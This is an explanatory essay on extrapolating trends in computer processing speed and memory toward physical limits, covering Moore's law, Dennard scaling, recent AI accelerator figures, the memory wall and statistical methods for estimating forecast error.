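# Extrapolating trends in processing speed and memory to their physical limits

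## The argument from hardware trends and what it assumes

To extrapolate a hardware trend, a forecaster picks a measure of processing speed or memory, works out how fast it has grown, and extends that growth into the future, often by several decades. Some forecasters extend it to the point where the laws of physics would forbid any further gain. The method became prominent in writing about advanced AI because it seemed to predict when machines would have as much computing power as a human brain.

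The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did most to popularise the argument from hardware trends. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec plotted the computing power that $1,000 bought between 1900 and 1997 and predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's capacity in the 2020s. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil drew a similar curve through 49 calculators and computers and expected the growth to continue throughout the twenty-first century. Both forecasts concern hardware, and Kurzweil wrote that enough computing power is necessary but not sufficient for human-level machine intelligence, since the software matters too.

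### Speed, memory and the things people count

The basic part of a modern computer is the transistor, an electronic switch. A voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others, and the on and off states represent the 1s and 0s of digital data. Manufacturers pack billions of transistors onto one chip. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a leading chip doubles at a regular interval. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, gave the interval as one year, and he later changed it to two. The law describes the number of components, but for decades smaller transistors also switched faster, so people came to use the name loosely for growth in speed as well.

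Processing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a machine does per second. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Older forecasts use MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is any single step in a program. There is no fixed conversion rate between MIPS and FLOP/s.

Memory needs two measures: capacity, which is how much data a machine can hold, in bits or in bytes of eight bits each, and bandwidth, which is the rate at which data moves between the memory and the processor. The physicist Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, illustrated the difference with an extreme case. A computer that stored one bit on each of 10^23 atoms, and read or wrote them one after another at 10^12 bits per second, would need 10^11 seconds for a single pass, which is more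 than 3,000 years (Lloyd gives a round figure of 10,000). Most of its capacity would therefore have very little practical use.

Processing speed and memory have tended to grow together. Moravec observed that computers had long kept to about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, so a typical machine could run through its whole memory in about a second. The ratio held because buyers kept asking whether the next dollar would do more good spent on speed or on memory.

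### Why steady growth makes a straight line

All these quantities have grown by a roughly constant percentage each year, and not by a constant amount. If a measure starts at x₀ and doubles every T years, its value after t years is

x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/T).

On ordinary graph paper this curve hugs the bottom of the page and then shoots upwards. A logarithmic plot spaces the vertical axis so that equal distances stand for equal factors: the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

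log₁₀ x(t) = log₁₀ x₀ + 0.301 × t/T,

which is the equation of a straight line. Its slope depends only on the doubling time T. A line that bends upwards means that the doubling time is shrinking, and one that bends downwards means that growth is slowing.

Suppose a computer performs one billion FLOP/s and the speed of its successors doubles every 18 months. Five years contain about 3.3 doublings, and 2^3.3 is about 10, so speed increases by one order of magnitude, to ten billion FLOP/s. *NMR Quantum Computation*, a paper from 2000, used the same conversion for the record of silicon chips. After 15 years, speed has doubled ten times and increased by three orders of magnitude. After 30 years, it has increased by six, to a million times the original speed.

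### The four premises

Forecasters seldom lay out their reasoning step by step, but the argument has this form:

1. Some measure of speed or memory has grown at a steady rate over a long period.
2. The technology will go on improving at that rate until it meets an intrinsic limit, one that comes from physics and not from anybody's circumstances.
3. That limit lies far above present levels.
4. Nothing else, such as rising cost, lack of demand or a decision to stop, will intervene first.

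The conclusion is that levels near the limit, and every level on the way there, will arrive on a schedule that one can date. The dating takes one line of arithmetic. If the level of interest is L, the wait is

t = T × log₂(L / x₀),

or the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to go.

Moravec's forecast applies the argument from hardware trends with the human brain as the target instead of a physical limit. Moravec compared the retina with computer vision programs that do similar work and estimated its processing speed at 1,000 MIPS. Multiplying by 100,000, because the brain is about that many times larger, gave 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. Personal computers passed 100 MIPS in 1997, according to Moravec's web summary of a forthcoming book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. That left a gap of a factor of a million, or 20 doublings. The gap closes around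 2017 if speed doubles every year, around 2027 if it doubles every 18 months, and around 2037 if it doubles every two years.

Over a long span, an error in the growth rate matters far more than an error in the estimate of the brain's computing power. If Moravec had underestimated the brain by a factor of 100, an 18-month doubling time would have closed the extra gap in ten years. Moravec reported that computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. Over thirty years, the first rate multiplies computing power by about 33,000 and the last by about a billion. Premise 1 therefore depends on a choice about which part of the record to trust, as well as on the record itself.

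The obvious difficulty with premise 2 is that every particular technology eventually stops improving. Kurzweil accepted this and expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019, but he held that a new technology would take over each time an old one leveled off, so the overall trend would continue. On premise 3, he thought computing would not approach the limits of matter and energy in this century, though it might within a couple of centuries.

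### The premise that usually goes unstated

Read literally, premise 2 already includes premise 4, because if the rate holds until physics stops it, nothing else has stopped it first. This makes premise 4 easy to overlook. The two are worth separating because premise 2 needs evidence about technology, namely whether engineers can keep finding improvements, while premise 4 needs evidence about whether people will keep paying the engineers, building the factories and buying the machines.

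If no decision to raise money, place orders or prohibit research will shift the date, then the trend is, in some sense, independent of human direction. Most forecasters never state this assumption; they simply extend the trend line without including a term for budgets or laws.

Kurzweil is an unusually frank exception. Kurzweil wrote that "we would have to repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition" to stop the progression. In *Are We Becoming an Endangered Species?*, Kurzweil called more intelligent computers an inescapable economic imperative for companies large and small. On this view, each firm must improve its products or lose its customers, so firms collectively cannot stop. The claim may be true, but it has to be checked against what companies and governments have done, because nothing in physics bears on it.

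Moravec's article gives a good reason to check premise 4, which can hold for one measure and fail for another in the same years. Between 1960 and 1990, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold, while the power available to individual AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Hardware got cheaper, but the money AI researchers could spend on a machine fell just as fast, from about $10 million in the mid-1960s to about $10,000 in the late 1980s. The trend in computing per dollar continued, but a forecaster who had extrapolated the computing power of AI research would have been wrong by several orders of magnitude because of funding decisions.

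### Room to grow and growth that fills the room

The claim that physical limits lie far above the performance of present machines is easily confused with the stronger claim that hardware trends will reach those limits on schedule. The first depends only on premise 3, while the second depends on all four premises.

The evidence for the weak claim is very good. Lloyd calculated that one kilogram of matter in one litre could hold at most about 10^31 bits, when laptops of the time held about 10^10. The gap is 21 orders of magnitude, or 70 doublings. Lloyd did not make the strong claim. He described Moore's law as "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature" and warned that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach the limits. Memory at the limit would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, so it would be difficult to contain.

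The same paper gives an example of a projection from the trend failing while the claim about physical limits still holds. Lloyd noted in 2000 that two more decades of exponential improvement would lead to computers working at the scale of single atoms, with perhaps 10^23 bits, and that no law of physics forbids such a machine. The trend would have produced one by 2020, but nobody had built one by 2026.

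A physical limit expressed as a date can look like a forecast. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman (2004) calculated that any civilisation in a universe whose expansion is accelerating could process at most about 10^120 bits of information. They concluded that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years. This matches a simple calculation, since reaching 10^120 takes about 400 doublings, and 400 doublings at 18 months each take 600 years. The 600 years is an upper limit on how long the trend could last if nothing else stopped it, and gives no reason to expect the trend to last even 60 years.

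Hardware may also have less room to improve than the known limits suggest. Markov (2014) points out in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that the engineering difficulties of emerging technologies may be signs of limits that nobody has yet identified. A calculated limit is therefore an upper bound, which later discoveries can only lower unless the calculation was wrong.

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) accepted the weak claim but rejected the strong one. Aaronson read Kurzweil as expecting present trends to continue more or less unabated until they hit fundamental physical limits, and agreed that the resulting future breaks no known law of physics. Aaronson's doubts were about human greed and stupidity, exhausted resources and the chance that civilisation destroys itself. These are doubts about premise 4, and calculating the ultimate capacity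 of matter cannot resolve them.

### Is it naive to extend a pattern?

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) attacked this style of reasoning as the "simple-minded extrapolation of an existing pattern". One of his examples is the direct link between brain and computer, through which people could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006. Enthusiasts inferred that by 2020 the method would be as fast as speech. Two measurements are weak evidence for a growth rate, and the inference also ignores what Nordmann saw as the critical obstacle, which is that sending any bits at all takes great concentration.

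Nordmann treated Moore's law with more respect, granting that it had predicted the development of semiconductors remarkably well. Nordmann attributed this partly to the industry's adopting the law as its road map and spending vast sums on research to keep up with it. But Nordmann objected that enthusiasts extend the law indefinitely, though the industry had never denied that physical limits would end it, and that they apply its curve to biology and the cognitive sciences, where nobody has established a similar record.

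Against the borrowed curves the objection seems to me decisive.

 It has less force against the record of computing itself, which covers about a century and several different technologies.

The best reply is that a long regularity is evidence even when nobody knows its cause. Sailors relied on tide tables for centuries before Newton explained the tides. Kurzweil made a similar point about computing, where chaotic struggles between rival inventors and firms add up to a smooth trend. People with detailed causal knowledge have also predicted progress less accurately than extrapolation of the trend. Moravec recounts that in the mid-1970s experienced engineers warned that progress in chips was nearly over. They argued that details of 3 micrometres were barely larger than the wavelength of the light that printed them, and that chips would soon generate too much heat to remove. They also warned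 that the impurity atoms implanted in the silicon to define each component had become so few that chance variation in their number would soon put most components out of specification. Progress then sped up. A similar round of warnings followed in 1996. *NMR Quantum Computation* cited an estimate that transistors would reach the limit of shrinking by about 2012, but chip makers kept shrinking them after that.

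The reply is weaker the more future conditions differ from those in the record. Moravec attributes the escape from the 1970s crisis to solutions that already existed in research laboratories and to the enormous resources the industry redirected to bring them into production. Nordmann's remark about the road map points to the same cause. Spending is therefore part of the known cause of the trend, which makes the trend more trustworthy while the spending continues and much less so afterwards. The record also contains no years in which computing as a whole came close to an ultimate limit, so it cannot show how growth behaves there. A century of data is decent support for a forecast of ten or twenty years but poor support for a forecast of a hundred.

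### The order of work

To use the argument responsibly, a forecaster has to supply each premise separately. The order matters because the early choices determine what the later steps are about.

1. Choose the measure and its unit. Transistors per chip, FLOP/s per dollar and memory bandwidth have different histories and different limits.
2. Collect the record, fit a curve and estimate the error. The curve need not be an exponential: *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, counted 16 articles that used S-shaped curves, which flatten towards a ceiling, and 9 that used exponential growth laws.
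3. Calculate the ultimate limit for that same measure, in the same unit.
4. Look for limits that would bind sooner, starting with those of the devices now in use.
5. Work out how much money, research and demand the trend has consumed so far, and how much it would need in order to continue.
6. State in what sense the trend is supposed to be independent of human decisions, and test that against cases in which people tried to change its course.
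7. Only then calculate a date, as a range, and name the premise that contributes most to its width.

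## Choosing which measure of speed or memory to extrapolate

For about thirty years it hardly mattered which measure of computing a forecaster picked. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks lists the most popular versions of the law: transistors per chip, the switching speed of those transistors, bits per memory chip and disk capacity. All of them doubled on broadly similar schedules, so "computing power" was a fair name for them collectively. A company designing a desktop computer could work out, a couple of years ahead, how much memory would fit on the board at launch and how fast the processor would run.

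Since about 2005 these quantities have grown at different rates, and the clock speed of processors has almost stopped growing.

### What shrinking a transistor used to do

The quantities rose together for a physical reason. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. Engineers call the result Dennard scaling. The power a transistor draws while switching is roughly

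P = C × V² × f,

where C is its capacitance (the charge it takes up per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second. Suppose a new generation of chips divides every length by 1.4, which is about the square root of 2, and divides the voltage by 1.4 as well.

1. Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the same piece of silicon.
2. The capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4, because the parts are smaller.
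3. V² falls by a factor of 2.
4. The transistor switches in less time, so f can rise by a factor of 1.4.
5. The power per transistor becomes (1/1.4) × (1/2) × 1.4, or half of what it was.

A chip with twice as many transistors in the same area, each using half the power, gives off the same heat per square millimetre as before. It performs 2.8 times as many switching operations per second, so each operation uses 2.8 times less energy. A single manufacturing step therefore raised the transistor count, speed and energy efficiency together, and a forecaster could extrapolate any one of them and get the others nearly right.

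### Why clock speed stalled

A processor's clock is the signal that sets the pace of its steps. Intel's fastest desktop processors ran at 33 MHz in 1990 and at 3.8 GHz at the end of 2004, so their clock speed doubled about every two years. Had the trend continued, desktop processors would run at nearly 8,000 GHz in 2026, but the fastest reach a little over 6 GHz.

The trend broke because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor leaks current even when it is off. To keep it fast at a lower supply voltage, designers must also lower its threshold, the voltage at which it turns on. Each reduction of 60 to 100 millivolts in the threshold multiplies the leakage by ten. The thermal energy of electrons at room temperature sets the 60-millivolt limit, so cleaner manufacturing cannot lower it. Supply voltages fell from 5 volts in the 1980s to about 1 volt in the mid-2000s and have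 changed little since.

If the voltage is fixed, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by a factor of 1.4 still lowers its capacitance by 1.4, but V² doesn't change. If the clock also speeds up by 1.4, each transistor draws as much power as before, and since twice as many fit in the same area, the heat per square millimetre doubles. Five such generations would multiply it by 32. Even at a constant clock speed, the heat rises by a factor of 1.4 each generation. Designers responded by keeping the clock speed roughly constant, leaving parts of the chip idle at any moment, and using the extra transistors to build several processors, or cores, that work in parallel.

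A rise in FLOP/s per chip has since come mostly from doing more things at once, which helps only with work that divides into parts. If 5% of a job has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make the job more than 20 times faster. Machine learning consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which divides very well. This is one reason why FLOP/s can still be used to forecast AI but not the response time of an old accounting program.

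### Current growth rates

**Transistors per chip.** In *What's next for computing?*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey (2026) compared the geometric mean transistor count of general-purpose processors (CPUs) for each year from 1975 to 2025 with a doubling every two years. He concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing".

The answer also depends on what counts as a chip. NVIDIA's A100 accelerator, a 2020 chip specialised for the arithmetic of machine learning, had 54 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. The company's Blackwell design of 2024 had 208 billion, but on two pieces joined in one package. The number of transistors therefore grew by 40% a year per package, almost exactly the pace of Moore's law, but by 18% a year per piece of silicon.

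**FLOP/s per chip.** *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman 2024, from the research group Epoch AI) reports that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic grew 36% a year. Special circuits and number formats for machine learning brought further gains.

The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that price-performance has grown 49% a year since 2023, replacing an older estimate of 37%. Epoch AI added up the peak performance of all the accelerators sold in each quarter, across 24 chip models, and divided the total by what buyers paid in constant 2025 dollars. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%, which just includes the older figure.

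Twelve quarters is a short record, and the growth was uneven. It was 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. But a longer comparison supports the average. In 2025 dollars, NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in nine years, which is also 49% a year.

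**Energy efficiency.** In chip data that Epoch AI compiled in January 2026, the A100 is listed at 400 watts and has 0.315 times the computing power of its successor, the H100 (2022), which is listed at 700 watts. Computing power per watt therefore rose by a factor of 1.8 in about two years, or 35% a year. This rate is rough because it comes from only two chips.

Google's accelerators, called TPUs, provide a consistent series of data on memory and speed. Between the second generation in 2017 and the seventh in 2025, memory per chip grew from 16 to 192 gigabytes and memory bandwidth from 600 to 7,370 gigabytes per second, both by about 37% a year. The chips' 16-bit speed grew faster, by 63% a year, from 46 to 2,300 trillion FLOP/s.

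**Price per bit.** The price of DRAM, the standard main memory of computers, has the longest record. *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* (AI Impacts, 2020) found that it fell about tenfold every five years from 1957 to 2020, but that from 2010 the rate slowed to roughly tenfold every 14 years. Memory prices rose in 2025 and 2026.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period and source |
|---|---|---|---|
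| Transistors per chip (CPUs) | Slowing against Moore's 41% | Slowing against Moore's 2 years | 1975–2025; Koomey, October 2026 |
| FLOP/s per chip, 16-bit | 36% | 2.3 years | Rahman, 2024 |
| Price-performance | 49% (36–66%) | 1.7 years | 2023–2025; Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Energy efficiency | About 35% | 2.3 years | A100 to H100, 2020–2022; calculated from Epoch AI, January 2026 |
| Memory capacity per chip | 36% | 2.2 years | Calculated from Google's TPUs, 2017–2025 |
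| Memory bandwidth per chip | 37% | 2.2 years | Calculated from Google's TPUs, 2017–2025 |
| DRAM bits per dollar, long run | 58% | 1.5 years | 1957–2020; AI Impacts, 2020 |
| DRAM bits per dollar, recent | 18% | 4.2 years | 2010–2020; AI Impacts, 2020 |

Seemingly small differences between these rates become large over 20 years. Growth of 36% a year multiplies a quantity by about 470 in that time, and growth of 49% a year multiplies it by about 2,900.

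Physics sets a ceiling on operations per joule and bits per kilogram, but not on price-performance, because no law of nature fixes the price of a chip. In Epoch AI's data, Google's sixth-generation TPU gives nearly six times as much performance per dollar as an H100. Part of the gap arises because Google's price is what it pays its manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's includes NVIDIA's profit. If NVIDIA halved its prices, the price-performance of its chips would double without any change in technology. Price-performance is the right measure for estimating what a given budget will buy in 2030, but a forecaster extrapolating to a physical limit needs energy efficiency or memory density.

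### An accelerator of late 2026

The table compares NVIDIA's Rubin, which the company presented in January 2026 and which is among the newest accelerators on the market, with its predecessor, the GB300. The speed and memory figures are the peak values in NVIDIA's specifications. The power figures come from a November 2026 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, for which NVIDIA (2026) reported 100.89 kW for a system with 32 Rubins and 60 kW for one with 48 GB300s. Each accelerator's power figure therefore includes its share of the power used by the rest of the system.

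| Per accelerator | GB300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 2.5 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 | 1.6 |
| 8-bit FLOP/s | 5 × 10^15 | 17.5 × 10^15 | 3.5 |
| 4-bit FLOP/s | 15 × 10^15 | 35–50 × 10^15 | 2.3–3.3 |
| Memory capacity | 288 GB | 288 GB | 1.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 2.8 |
| System power | 1.3 kW | 3.2 kW | 2.5 |

The lower 4-bit figure for Rubin is for training a model, and the higher one is for running it. The improvement over one generation ranges from none to a factor of 3.5, depending on the row.

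The gain in energy efficiency depends on how it is measured. On peak 8-bit arithmetic, Rubin does about 1.4 times as much per kilowatt as the GB300. In the benchmark, which measured how quickly each system could serve a large language model called Kimi K3, the Rubin system produced 410 tokens (fragments of words) per second per kilowatt, against 37 for the GB300, a factor of 11. In August, NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) had reported a factor of up to 30 on a different set of tasks.

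These larger ratios depend on the test conditions. NVIDIA compared the systems at a minimum of 50 tokens per second for every user, where the GB300 system handled 48 requests at once and the Rubin system handled 1,024. A gain measured under one service requirement is useful to a company with that requirement, but it does not belong on the same graph as operations per joule.

### Fewer bits per number

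The table's three rows for FLOP/s describe the same chip doing less and less precise arithmetic. A 16-bit format can represent 65,536 values, an 8-bit format 256 and a 4-bit format only 16. Epoch AI explains that formats with more bits are more precise but need more storage and computation, and that AI developers have been moving towards formats with fewer bits.

Measuring a new chip in a lower-precision format than the old one exaggerates the growth in speed. The A100 performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second in 2020. Rubin's 16-bit speed is 13 times that, which implies a doubling every 1.6 years. Rubin's 4-bit training speed is 112 times the A100's 16-bit speed, which implies a doubling every 11 months.

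The extra speed from using fewer bits per number is useful wherever a model works just as well with less precise numbers, but this source of growth is limited. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and two more would leave one bit per number. A forecaster can avoid the problem by extrapolating speed in a single number format, as Rahman did, or by multiplying operations per second by the bits per number, as Epoch AI did for price-performance.

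### Nanometre names

Chip makers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length, such as 5, 3 or 2 nanometres. Until the 1990s the name matched the size of a feature on the chip, but it no longer does. In a typical 3-nanometre process, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart and the finest wires are about 23 nanometres apart.

Progress is therefore slower than the names suggest. Going from 5 to 3 nanometres should fit 2.8 times as many components into the same area. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC advertised about a 1.6-fold gain for logic circuits in its main 3-nanometre process, and its on-chip memory cells stayed the same size.

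They also make the end look closer than it is. A silicon atom is about 0.2 nanometres across. If each generation shrinks lengths by a factor of 1.4, a process whose features really measured 2 nanometres would reach the width of an atom in about seven generations. A wire spacing of 20 nanometres would take about 13. Other obstacles will arise long before either point, but the choice of starting length nearly doubles the estimate. Transistors per square millimetre is a safer measure, since anyone can check it against a finished chip.

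### Buying more chips

Some widely quoted figures describe the world's whole stock of AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that total computing capacity from AI chips has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. Individual chips have improved much more slowly.

Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's combined sales of the H100 and its close variant, the H200, rose from about 57,000 chips in the first quarter of 2023 to 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024. The computing power sold per quarter therefore grew 14-fold in 18 months, while the arithmetic speed of each chip stayed the same.

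For the market as a whole, Epoch AI's quarterly table shows that spending on the chips it covers rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a factor of 16, while performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5. The computing power sold per quarter therefore grew 40-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that growth came from higher spending and one quarter from better performance per dollar.

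Growth within a single quarter can also come mostly from more chips rather than better ones. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of TPUs shipped by Google's partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by 65%, so computing power per chip rose by only about 20%. Extrapolating installed computing power therefore mostly means extrapolating how many chips are bought.

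### The memory wall

Processors' arithmetic speed has grown faster than the rate at which memory supplies them with data. Engineers call the resulting bottleneck the memory wall. Google's second-generation TPU could perform 77 operations for each byte that arrived from memory, and the seventh generation could perform 312. A program that does fewer than 312 operations per byte leaves part of the seventh-generation chip idle.

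Suppose a Rubin is running a language model for one user. The model consists of 70 billion numbers, called parameters, stored at 8 bits each, and it has to use all of them to produce each token.

1. The parameters fill 70 gigabytes. At 22 terabytes per second, reading them from memory takes 70 × 10^9 / (22 × 10^12) seconds, or 3.2 milliseconds.
2. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 140 billion operations. At 17.5 × 10^15 per second, they take 0.008 milliseconds.

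The arithmetic circuits are busy 0.25% of the time. A chip with ten times the FLOP/s and the same memory would produce tokens at almost the same speed. Doubling the bandwidth without adding FLOP/s would double the speed.

Operators get around this by serving many users together, so that each parameter read from memory is used for all of them. In this example, about 400 simultaneous requests would keep the arithmetic circuits fully occupied. But each conversation also needs memory to store its text so far, and conversations are getting long. In the coding and office tasks of the MLPerf test, NVIDIA found that the median length grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. With enough long conversations, memory fills up before the arithmetic circuits are fully occupied.

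Moving data also takes far more energy than processing it. Chip designers often use estimates based on early-2010s technology, in which multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 1 picojoule and fetching data from ordinary memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules. Modern accelerators reduce the energy needed to fetch data by stacking high-bandwidth memory right beside the processor. This memory has become scarce enough to limit AI chip production, so Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used its projected shipments to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers could make up to 2027.

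Processing speed does not outgrow memory bandwidth every year. From the GB300 to Rubin, bandwidth grew faster than 16-bit speed, though more slowly than 8-bit speed. Over longer periods, a forecaster interested in running AI models should extrapolate both bandwidth and FLOP/s, and expect whichever is scarcer to limit how fast the models run.

### Hardware and what AI can do

Epoch AI's work in 2026 measured how far FLOP/s can diverge from useful output. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) built an index that compares accelerators at inference (running a trained model) and accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Li then combined the index with chip sales data and reported that November, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit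 computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

One year of data is too little to establish a trend, but if both rates held for five years, inference capacity would grow about 2,000-fold and computing power about 120-fold. A forecaster who used one in place of the other would be off by a factor of 17. Inference capacity is also a measure of hardware, so it leaves out any improvement in the models.

Prices reflect those improvements. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or a factor of about 13 a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) had earlier estimated a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Hardware accounts for little of the decline. If hardware performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.49 a year, other changes must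 account for the remaining factor of nearly 9. The candidates are better algorithms, smaller models that match older large ones, fuller use of each chip, and competition between sellers.

Competition makes the figure hard to interpret as a measure of technical progress. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until rivals catch up. The rate also varies with the task, from 7–10 times a year on games to 16–19 times on mathematics, and even the slowest of these rates is much faster than any trend in chips.

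A falling price for a fixed level of performance is also different from a rise in the best performance available. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress in the best performance has come from models that cost more to run. Developers have also been using more hardware to make these models. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. More hardware does increase capability, but the amount gained from a given increase in hardware keeps changing.

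In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, an OpenAI model from the o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, for about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, a 725-fold reduction in price. At Epoch AI's rate, the computing power that a dollar buys would have grown by a factor of 1.8 over 18 months.

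## Fitting the trend and estimating the forecast error

After choosing a measure, forecasters usually plot its logarithm against time and fit a straight line. The standard statistics for a fitted line make long forecasts look far more precise than they are, so forecasters need a different method to estimate the error.

### Fitting a line to the logarithms

The standard model is

y_t = y₀ + μt + e_t,

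where y_t is the natural logarithm of the measure in year t, μ is the growth per year, and e_t is the vertical distance between that year's point and the line. The method of least squares picks the y₀ and μ that make the sum of the squared distances as small as possible. The slope then gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / μ = 0.693 / μ.

A slope of 0.35 means a doubling time of 2.0 years. Suppose the software reports a standard error of 0.01, so that the true slope probably lies between 0.33 and 0.37. The doubling time is then between 1.9 and 2.1 years, and a 30-year forecast should be right to within a factor of 1.8.

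That margin is much too narrow because the calculation assumes that each year's distance from the line is independent of the previous year's, which is seldom true in records of technology. For example, Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, fitted exponential growth in two stages to the transistor density of Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013. Every point from 1999 onwards lay well above the fitted line.

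Forecasters often defend a trend by quoting its R², the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for. R² is high almost automatically for a series that grows steadily, since most of the variation is the growth itself. If a quantity doubles every two years for 20 years and yearly readings typically miss the line by a factor of 1.4, the line still has an R² of 0.97. Even if a series has no trend and every yearly change is pure chance, a line fitted to the running total of those changes has an R² of about 0.44 on average, however long the record.

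A formula can also fit past data well and still forecast badly. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six formulas for the falling cost of technologies. They dropped the economist William Nordhaus's formula because it made large, erratic errors on later costs, even though it fitted past costs well. It let cost depend on both time and cumulative production, and they could not separate the two effects in the data.

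### The random walk with drift

In the straight-line model, a bad year's effect is temporary, and the forecast for the following year is back on the line. Nagy and colleagues' forecast for solar electricity, based on costs up to 2009, therefore starts with a sharp one-year drop, because recent costs had been above the line.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a model in which growth continues from wherever the measure now stands:

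y_t = y_{t−1} + μ + n_t.

Here μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K, the yearly volatility. If a new factory opens a year late, the industry does not make up the lost year, so the delay affects all later data. Farmer and Lafond found that this model forecast more accurately on average than the regression line, especially over short horizons.

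The model also gives a formula for the forecast error. Let m be the number of yearly changes in the record and τ the number of years ahead.

1. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the m past changes. Call the estimate μ̂. The forecast is today's value plus μ̂τ.
2. The true future value is today's value plus μτ plus the sum of τ new shocks.
3. The error is therefore τ(μ − μ̂) plus the sum of the new shocks.
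4. Each shock has variance K², and the shocks are independent, so their sum has variance τK².
5. An average of m changes has variance K²/m. The forecast multiplies the mistake in μ̂ by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ² and makes it τ²K²/m.
6. Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the two variances add up:

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from future random shocks, which would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly, and the τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the drift. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the record, and at longer horizons the error in the drift contributes more.

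### Errors at 10 and 30 years

For the price of a transistor, Farmer and Lafond had 38 yearly figures, which give 37 changes. The logarithm of the price fell by 0.50 a year on average, or 39% a year, with a volatility of 0.24. At a horizon of 10 years the variance is

0.24² × (10 + 10²/37) = 0.73.

The standard deviation is the square root, 0.86, and e^0.86 is 2.4. The typical error is therefore a factor of 2.4 in either direction. At 30 years the variance is

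0.24² × (30 + 30²/37) = 3.13,

which gives a standard deviation of 1.77 and a typical error of a factor of 5.9. The table adds the 95% range, which is about two standard deviations each way, and two other cases.

| Series | Typical error, 10 years | 95% range, 10 years | Typical error, 30 years | 95% range, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor price (K = 0.24, m = 37) | 2.4 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 34 |
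| The same with a short record (K = 0.24, m = 10) | 2.9 | 8.6 | 14 | 190 |
| DRAM price (K = 0.38, m = 36) | 3.9 | 15 | 17 | 280 |

Each error is a factor by which the true value could be higher or lower than the forecast. The errors seem smaller when expressed in years. The central forecast is that the price of transistors will fall by a factor of 3.3 million over 30 years. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 34 in seven years, so an error of that size would put the forecast off by seven years in either direction. With a short record, the forecast could be off by more than ten years either way.

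### How the formula did in backtests

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula by hindcasting, which means making forecasts from past dates using only the data available then and comparing them with what happened. They started with 66 technologies, from hard disks to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts at horizons of up to 20 years, each using only five yearly changes in cost.

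The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected under the simple model. Good and bad years tend to cluster, so Farmer and Lafond let 63% of each shock carry over into the next year. They chose that percentage to match the observed errors, which makes the good match afterwards less impressive. With the carry-over, the 95% range for transistor prices widens to a factor of 10 at 10 years and about 125 at 30 years.

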